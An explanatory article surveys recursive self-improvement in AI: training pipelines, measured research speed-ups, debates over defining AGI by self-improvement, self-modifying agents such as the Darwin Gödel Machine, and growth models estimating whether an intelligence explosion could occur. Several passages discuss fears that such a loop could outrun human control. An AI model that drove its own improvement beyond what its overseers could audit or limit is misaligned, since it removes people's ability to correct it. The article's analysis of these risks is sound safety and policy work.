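# Recursive self-improvement as a definition of AGI, and whether AI that speeds up its own development can be audited or limited

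## What recursive self-improvement is and how AI models are improved

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn contributes more to the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history. It became a practical matter in 2026, because the companies that make the most capable AI models began to report how much of their own research those models do. People disagree about whether RSI is what would make a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a contested term for AI with broad abilities at about human level). They also disagree about how fast the process would go, whether it would endanger humanity, and whether anyone outside the companies could check or limit it. Much of the disagreement depends on how AI models are improved.

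### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers write a training program to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The program adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well at whatever the program rewards.

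In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the correct continuation more likely. A pretrained network can continue almost any text but is poor at completing tasks, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug. A test, another model or a person scores each attempt, and the program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Staff then measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities, and test its alignment, meaning how far its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Finally, the company releases the model, often to its own staff before the public, so a new model can be working on its successor before outsiders have tried it.

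A model can improve on the one before because of more compute (the computing power used to train models, run them or test research ideas), better methods or better data. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that chips deliver roughly 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and that spending on them has grown about 2.5-fold a year. It also reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, or sixfold by some estimates.

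That fall comes from better methods, and researchers measure it in compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new training recipe gets from one chip what used to take three, its multiplier is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains. With the figures above, it grows by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or about 11 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten because every factor is uncertain. They attribute most of the gain in methods to many small changes, and only a little to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design that underlies current models.

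The contribution of data is harder to measure. Developers filter out bad text and write new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They also increasingly train models on material that AI produces. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already improves its successors this way.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone at an AI company suspects that feeding the training text to the network in a different order would save compute. The idea then has to pass through six steps.

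1. Propose the idea. Models can suggest experiments, but people still decide which problems deserve attention.
2. Write the code. This is now largely AI's work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase by May 2026. People direct the work and review it.
3. Run the experiment. Researchers try the new order on a small model first, since a full training run is too expensive to spend on a guess. AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) can launch the job, watch it and repair it. The supply of compute limits how many such jobs can run.
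4. Judge the result. A model can read off the numbers. Whether to trust them is still largely a human decision, and a hard one, because a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one.
5. Train the successor. The company combines the changes that survived and commits a large share of its compute to a full run. People make that commitment, though agents help to keep the run alive. When an upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two to three days.
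6. Put the successor to work on the next idea. If it is better than its predecessor at any of the earlier steps, the next turn goes faster or gets further. People still decide when to deploy it and what to let it do.

People and AI models can share the work within a single step of AI research. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Within those limits, the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, judged the results, shared their findings and tried again. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

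### Three things that go by the name

The Associated Press reports in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), carried by ABC News, that leading AI companies "have different definitions for recursive self-improvement." Some count any contribution from AI to the next model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone, and in all the term is used for at least three situations.

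In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, people use AI as a tool to develop AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have done this for years, using one generation of models to write code for the next.

At a later stage, AI does most of the work while people set the direction and check the results. Parts of the leading companies had reached this stage by September 2026. Anthropic said then that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

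The strong form is the closed loop, in which the cycle needs no human researchers. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for this form, meaning a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines RSI more broadly than Anthropic does. He applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun, because it has by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's. The broad definition is useful because it leaves open the disputed question of how far the process goes. But saying that RSI is under way then conveys very little, unless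 the speaker adds how much of the work AI does.

The "self" in the name also misleadingly suggests a single program that rewrites its own source code, as older writing on the subject described. A model such as Claude has little source code of its own to rewrite, because its abilities lie in its weights, which training produces. When Claude helps to improve Claude, it writes training code, prepares data and runs experiments, and the result is another model with newly trained weights. Ord counts both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system as RSI. The difference matters in practice because building a successor requires large amounts of compute, time for training and, so far, a company's decision to go ahead. Each of these gives people a chance to inspect the process or intervene that they wouldn't have with a program quietly editing itself.

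### From Good's machine to the company laboratory

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in AI ability driven by AI improving AI. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

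The first part of Good's argument is nearly true by definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, for the gains to build on one another. Good gave no argument that this would happen. Later writers have quantified this premise with a feedback parameter, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort.

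Good also started from a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task, whereas the AI that now helps with AI research is uneven and in some respects weaker than the people it works for. Good did expect an earlier stage, before any ultraintelligent machine existed, in which people and machines in very close partnership would do the best intellectual work. In a paper drafted in 1963, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and learn through positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fairly good description of a current model.

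Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that self-improvement could start at a lower level of intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario a single "seed AI", a system designed for self-improvement, that grows extremely fast into a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong describes a program that may begin with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code over many rounds, without human help, until it reaches or passes the human level. Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing from 2001.

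The companies took up the phrase in earnest in 2026. Anthropic published its account of AI building itself on 4 June, and Scientific American reported on it and on the company's view that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI was headlined *RSI Is the New AGI*. By then the companies were describing a research organisation in which AI takes over one task after another, whereas Yudkowsky had described one program growing on its own.

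### Measuring the speed-up

Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research mix several quantities. Code is the easiest to count and the least informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, has examined what such a figure implies when other work limits output. If an engineer used to spend half the week coding and half on the design and meetings that every piece of code requires, making coding instant would let them finish at most twice as much. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the other work also got faster or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

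Researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers get work done with AI than without it, is closer to what matters. Asking researchers is easy but less reliable than running an experiment, since people tend to overestimate the help they get. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI.

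Overall acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. Measuring it requires a capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. METR used this kind of measure in its study of Anthropic and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

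An example shows why uplift and acceleration come apart. Suppose AI makes every researcher at a company four times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour quadruples and research compute stays the same, methods improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. In the DeepMind figures, better methods multiply effective compute by 3 a year, and chips and spending together multiply it by 3.75. Speeding up methods by 2.1 raises their factor from 3 to about 10.5, so effective compute grows about 39-fold a year instead of 11-fold. If the capability index rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, quadrupling labour makes the index rise about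 1.5 times as fast.

The exponents are a modelling assumption, and the result depends on the inputs. If the company had also quadrupled its research compute, the same uplift would have corresponded to an acceleration of about 2.4. Inferring uplift from acceleration is no more reliable, because a company can speed up by buying more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy allows for this by setting two conditions in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of research by AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

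## The view that self-improvement is what makes an AI an AGI

Anthropic can apply its threshold for dramatic acceleration without deciding whether any of its models is an AGI. A bolder proposal combines the two questions by defining an AGI as an AI that can take over the work of improving AI, whatever else it can or cannot do. People imply this definition more often than they state it, but it is worth taking seriously because it avoids some of the problems that make older definitions hard to use.

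### The case for the definition

Most abilities matter in proportion to the work they do, as when an AI that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer changes the practice of law. But an AI that does AI research as well as a whole laboratory could change how soon every other ability arrives. If a single ability is to mark the start of a new era, this is the strongest candidate. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, observes that people often use "AGI" to predict a phase change, after which the world will be very different. She advises them to name the milestone they think would trigger the change. The first candidate she lists is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Anyone who wants "AGI" to mean the point when everything changes could reasonably attach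 the term to that milestone.

The definition also avoids arguments over which human skills an AGI must have. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could enter a stranger's home and make coffee. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. Google DeepMind researchers proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023, but they didn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must perform to count as general. Every available test is also flawed, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial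 general intelligence remains murky*.

If self-improvement is the criterion for AGI, nobody has to decide whether an AGI must be able to do things like make coffee. A missing skill that matters to AI research will show up as slower progress, and any other missing skill is irrelevant. The criterion also suggests a yes-or-no test of whether an AI company's AI keeps improving after the people are removed.

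### Who comes close to holding it

Richard Socher comes closest to holding this view. His company, Recursive Superintelligence, emerged in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and the aim of building AI that redesigns itself without human involvement. In an interview with Brandom (2026), *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, Socher complained that many people already see recursive self-improvement when an AI makes some other system better. He called that "just improvement". In his view, recursive self-improvement requires "the entire process of ideation, implementation, and validation of research ideas" to run automatically.

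Even Socher doesn't define AGI this way. His goal is superintelligence, and the launch announcement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* calls self-improvement the "fastest path" to it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with its own RSI laboratory, also treats RSI as a stage in a plan, the third of four. The first two stages are models designed for agents and an automated scientist. In the last, countries with modest computing power can build advanced AI too.

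OpenAI changed its emphasis within three days. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, still gives AGI as the company's mission but measures progress "toward RSI". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of RSI the same day, "I think it's their new AGI". His comment is a fair description of a new goal, but it isn't evidence of a new definition of AGI, which OpenAI didn't offer.

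*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions of AGI into five families, none of which is based on self-improvement. Their criteria for AGI are performing tasks, replacing human labour, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a human psychological profile, and learning new skills efficiently. The classification includes only definitions that a named author or organisation has stated precisely, so it would miss a view that people merely imply. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a Chinese article on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the industry's new buzzword, distinguishes AGI, which concerns whether AI can do general intellectual work as well as people, from RSI, which concerns whether AI can change the system that produces its abilities.

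### Stating it as a test

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, gives the idea most of the precision it needs. Imagine that the leading AI company dismisses all its technical staff. By Cotra's definition, AI research is fully automated if the company's technical progress on relevant benchmarks then slows by less than 25%. She admits that the figure is arbitrary, and places it within a series of milestones that depend on three speeds: the speed of people and AI together, of AI alone, and of people alone. The cost of losing the people is

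1 − (speed of AI alone ÷ speed of both together)

and the cost of losing the AI is the same formula with people in place of AI. The speeds in the table are invented, with people and AI together set at 100.

| Milestone | Condition | AI alone | People alone | Cost of losing the people | Cost of losing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI alone makes at least some progress | 5 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
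| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | 60 | 30 | 40% | 70% |
| Full automation | Losing the people costs less than 25% | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Supremacy | Progress is faster without the people | 105 | 20 | −5% | 80% |

The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. In Cotra's example, farming would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without its machines, but it would lose everything without its people, because the machines can't run a farm on their own. So farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Chess is at the other extreme, where a human partner only holds back a strong program. An AI company whose engineers can no longer imagine working without Claude may still, like a farm, produce nothing without its people.

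In April 2026, Cotra thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy at AI research, meaning it could not keep the research going without people. She wrote that agents left to themselves would likely get stuck and that progress would halt within weeks. But she added that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. It would be easy to miss, because no company has a reason to hand its research over to AI that can barely do it.

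Toner's reading of RSI is close to this approach. She told TechCrunch in *RSI Is the New AGI* that companies using AI for as much of their research as they can are not yet doing RSI, because the classic definition is that "there are no humans needed". "Needed" can mean more than one thing. At adequacy, research can continue without people, though perhaps very slowly, while at supremacy people are not needed even for speed. Cotra's 25% test lies between the two and has the advantage of being quantitative.

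Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, prefers to call RSI "a continuum" on which every company is making progress. He also said in May 2026 that RSI as people usually describe it would be "a next level of acceleration" and that the industry wasn't quite there. A continuum is probably the better description of how automation happens, since AI takes over tasks one at a time. But a definition of AGI needs a cut-off, and when AGI arrives depends on where that cut-off is set.

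Cotra's test needs more detail before anyone could apply it. It must specify how long the people stay away, because agents might keep up the pace for a month using ideas the researchers left behind and then stall. It must also specify which people leave. Cotra treats the production of chips, power plants and other hardware as a separate domain with its own adequacy, parity and supremacy milestones, making six in total. An AI could therefore pass the research test while thousands of people still made its chips. That seems right, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the same for autonomous self-improvement, provided that one specifies how much people do and where. No company will dismiss its researchers to run the test, but one could give agents a share of its compute for several months with no human help and compare their results with those of an ordinary team.

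Cotra's test also measures only whether AI can work without people, but recursive self-improvement requires more than independence. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Yudkowsky reserved the term RSI for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a practical version of this criterion, under which a change that the system keeps must alter how it produces the next improvement. A fully automated company whose models became better at poetry but no better at research would pass Cotra's test without any recursion. The most defensible definition therefore requires that AI can continue AI research with little loss when the people leave, and that its improvements make it better at that research. It does not require progress to speed up.

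### Two rival definitions

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by breadth in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). An AI qualifies if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". They give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people, following a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. The 2025 results were uneven. Aguilera Briones describes them as strong in knowledge-dense areas and critically deficient in basic machinery such as long-term memory storage.

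OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to what most people would notice in their own lives, but it is hard to apply without evidence on how much labour AI replaces. Aguilera Briones could not reach a clear verdict with it using evidence published in 2024 and 2025.

These definitions can disagree about a model even when the facts about it are agreed. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the model likely marks the onset of AGI in the charter's sense. Three days later, the company wrote that people still chose the direction of its research and decided which results to follow up and which systems to release. So even if Astra is an AGI by the economic definition, it isn't one by the self-improvement definition.

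The breadth definition has one practical advantage over the self-improvement definition, because anyone with access to a released model can give it a battery of cognitive tests. Only the company that develops a model has the information needed to find out what would happen to its research without its researchers. This is awkward for the self-improvement definition, since its main attraction is that it can serve as a test.

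### Self-improvement without generality

Several existing systems improve AI, or even themselves, without being general in any ordinary sense. The clearest case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, which Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, the parent modifies itself, and the program tests the offspring and keeps the promising ones. The agent changes the software around a language model, such as its tools and the way it works through a problem, but not the model itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) acknowledges that the system also cannot modify the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents. Sakana AI reports that the agent raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.

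Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on algorithms rather than on itself. A language model proposes variations on a program, and an automatic test determines which ones are kept. People supply the problem and the test, and the search procedure stays the same. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that some of its discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. When Google DeepMind announced the system in 2025, it reported that one such discovery had cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%.

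Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has since joined Anthropic, built a project called auto-research, in which groups of agents look for better ways to train a small language model. Karpathy sets the goal and the size of the model, which is about that of the 2019 model GPT-2, and the agents change the training. The gains were mostly minor, and in March 2026 he wrote that the work was not novel or ground-breaking research "(yet)". Socher's company has gone further with similar work. It says, in a press release that Amazon (2026) published in July, that its automated system set new records on three benchmarks, in one case beating a leaderboard that people had spent two years improving.

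These examples show that an AI can improve AI without being an AGI, so any definition that requires only that is too loose. The Darwin Gödel Machine even meets the recursion condition to some degree, since the modified agent makes the next modification. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go further by making the modification procedure itself editable. These systems still fall far short of the abilities of a well-educated adult.

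A defender can correctly answer that none of these systems would pass Cotra's test. Chen and colleagues would call them examples of bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed, external standard. They distinguish this from open-ended RSI, in which a system also changes the standard or the mechanism that improves it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern the bounded kind. These examples therefore don't refute the stricter definition. A harder question for that definition is whether an AI could run a frontier laboratory by itself and still be narrow.

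An AI that could run such a laboratory would need fairly broad abilities, including planning, statistics, clear writing, and judgement about which ideas should get scarce compute. But these fall well short of everything an educated adult can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent training has improved models mainly on tasks with automatically checkable answers, notably code and mathematics, and that strength there doesn't imply strength elsewhere. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, argues that a crude form of RSI has already begun but expects the eventual result to be "jagged", superb at some things and poor at others. An AI that could run a laboratory but not a primary-school classroom would therefore meet the self-improvement definition of AGI without meeting one that requires the abilities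 of an educated adult.

Defenders of this view can still argue that such an AI could build whatever abilities it lacked. Socher expects something like this, with automation spreading from AI research to other research and eventually to the physical world. That may be right, but a forecast of what self-improvement would produce is not evidence that the AI is already general.

### Generality without self-improvement

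Most well-educated adults could not train a frontier model, yet nobody doubts that they are generally intelligent. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall argued that if people eventually built an AI equal to a person, that AI could in time build another of the same level, but it wouldn't follow that either the AI or the people could improve themselves without limit. Hall estimated that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI work a thousand times as fast, taking a university course in ten minutes, but a faster mind may still have the same limits. He noted that chimpanzees would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked at it.

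Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and tends to get stuck in one way of thinking. The scientific community has no obvious limit, because it can try many ways of thinking and keep those that work. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, they can build one that emulates the community. On this account, unlimited self-improvement requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which is a higher bar than a single AI at the level of an ordinary adult.

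Only the logical half of this argument is secure. The conclusion about communities rests on an analogy with human science, which has not hit a ceiling so far, but that is weak evidence that it has none. The gap between the two levels may also be small in practice, because software is easy to copy and anyone who has one AI researcher can run thousands. Hall also got the order of events wrong. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming is among the things that current models do best. Self-improvement and generality are different properties, and automated AI research might therefore arrive before an AI with the full range of human abilities. It might equally arrive after one, especially if, as some argue, self-amplification begins when the gains from research balance its rising difficulty, and not at any particular level of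 intelligence.

### When "AGI" carries a forecast

The automation of AI research is a very useful milestone because it shows a government or a company whether the people who now direct the work are still necessary to it, which a score for breadth does not. The milestone is useful without being called AGI. Toner would drop the term "AGI" altogether. She argues that it was a helpful pointer when all existing systems were far from every definition, but today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.

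Calling the milestone "AGI" does harm when people also use the term to make predictions. If an AGI is defined as an AI that sets off an intelligence explosion, then "AGI will lead to an intelligence explosion" is true by definition and contains no information about any real system. Nobody could identify an AGI until the explosion had happened, which is also too late for the milestone to serve as a warning.

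People usually make the prediction without stating it. Someone who hears OpenAI welcome the AGI era, and who takes AGI to mean runaway self-improvement, will conclude that it has begun. Someone else with the same definition will notice that it hasn't and dismiss the claim about Astra as empty. Both treat a statement about economic work as one about a feedback loop. Brockman's own use of the term does little to clarify it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The definition also has practical consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made AGI a contractual trigger, and Aguilera Briones argues that whoever fixes the definition decides when it becomes possible to announce that AGI has arrived, which can move valuations and set off or delay regulation.

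The same slippage affects RSI. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear RSI could set off an explosion in which AI outruns human control. That is a claim about consequences and needs its own argument. Scribner (2026) notes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that crossing the RSI threshold is not a danger by itself. It is not an explosion by itself either. In the table's example of full automation, the company without its staff advances at 80% of its former speed. If its AI became better at research more slowly than the remaining improvements became harder to find, the company would meet both conditions of the definition, but its progress would still slow every year.

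## The view that the loop would speed itself up and shorten timelines

Progress at a fully automated AI company could get steadily faster or steadily slower. Better AI adds to the company's research labour, which speeds progress up, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which slows it down. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the first effect would be larger. They usually argue from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general, which they adapt to the case where the research produces the researchers.

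### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let L be the amount of research labour. Jones's model makes the growth rate of A (its percentage increase per year) proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

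In an ordinary industry, L grows only as fast as firms hire, and they have to keep hiring just to hold the growth rate steady. Full automation removes that limit. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to A even if the company buys no more chips. Putting A in place of L, and leaving out constants, gives

dA/dt = A · A^λ · A^(−β)

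where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A leaves a growth rate of A^(λ−β). This rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The feedback parameter r is λ/β. To see why this ratio counts doublings, suppose research labour doubles once and then stays put. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then sinks as ideas get harder. It is back where it started once A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings. If r is above 1, one doubling of labour yields more than one doubling of efficiency, and that supplies more than one doubling of labour for the next round. If r is below 1, each round of gains brings a smaller one after it. (Ord writes the equation with a single exponent, 1 + λ − β, and calls that r. It passes 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.)

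With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how far these cases diverge, with the length of the first doubling as one unit of time.

| Total gain in efficiency | Time at λ = 1.2 | Time at λ = 1 | Time at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
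| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | Never | Never |

At λ = 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 7.7 times the length of the first. That can't happen in practice, because any task needs some minimum of computation, a chip performs a finite number of operations a second, and experiments take time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the formula to hold all the way, and compares it to the early part of an S-shaped curve, which can rise explosively for a long stretch before it flattens. The table also shows that a ceiling affects how far the process goes much more than how soon it gets there. At λ = 1.2, software that could improve only a thousandfold would reach its limit after 5.8 units of time, and software that could improve a millionfold would reach its limit after 7.2.

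The speed of an explosion depends on more than r. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole sequence would take 15 times as long as the first doubling instead of 7.7 times. The total time therefore also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Software efficiency that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months, and 7.7 times that is nearly five years. If automation first made research five times as fast, the same sequence would take about a year. So the most dramatic forecasts require both a large jump in speed when AI takes over and a loop that accelerates afterwards.

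The model may be too conservative in one respect, because it is based only on growth in the number of AI researchers the chips can run and holds their intelligence constant. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from the years when people did the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, March 2025) compared the two rates and found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1 in their model. Eth and Davidson concluded that the first AI able to fully automate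 AI development could lead to dramatically better systems within months, even if compute stayed fixed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the uncertainty substantial. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is no longer a fringe calculation.

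Changing the inputs widens the range further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives an r of exactly 1. It also lists other published estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If effort still triples each year, these estimates give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. The lowest implies that gains would fade and the highest implies an explosion, though the two measure different things and the tenfold figure is probably closer to what matters for a frontier model.

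Past software progress may also overstate what AI could achieve without more chips, because some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a network design with a compute multiplier of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run a hundred thousand times larger. In historical data, the rise from 1.1 to 4 would look like better software, although it came from the larger run. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. Companies could settle the point by publishing their measurements.

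It therefore seems somewhat more likely than not that r is above 1. Every estimate also comes from a period when people did most of the research and the supply of compute grew along with the number of researchers.

### When each round takes time

In the equation, every improvement feeds back immediately. In a real company, an improvement helps with research only after the company has built it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible. If each trip takes at least a month, for example, efficiency cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per trip. That would require the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when the company could shorten the generation time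 no further.

Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. If dA/dt equals A log A, software that starts at 10 reaches about 500 after one interval, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. To people living through it, the difference between this and infinite growth would hardly matter.

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, builds the delay into the model from the start. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

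R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small advance in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder the advance makes further progress. Suppose an advance could add 3% to later productivity, 60% of the gain survives, and research becomes 2% harder. R is then 0.6 × 3 / 2, or 0.9, and the effect shrinks with each successive model. If faster review raised the surviving share to 80%, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow. In the simple model above, where every gain survives and feeds back without delay, R equals r.

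Burtsev's version separates speed from self-amplification. Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress, but in his basic model it doesn't change R. A company can therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, and R can pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration. The delay also limits how fast the effect of an advance can grow. If R is 1.2, the effect can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per development cycle, however much research the company does in that cycle. R can also fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out, which would end the explosion until someone found a new line of research.

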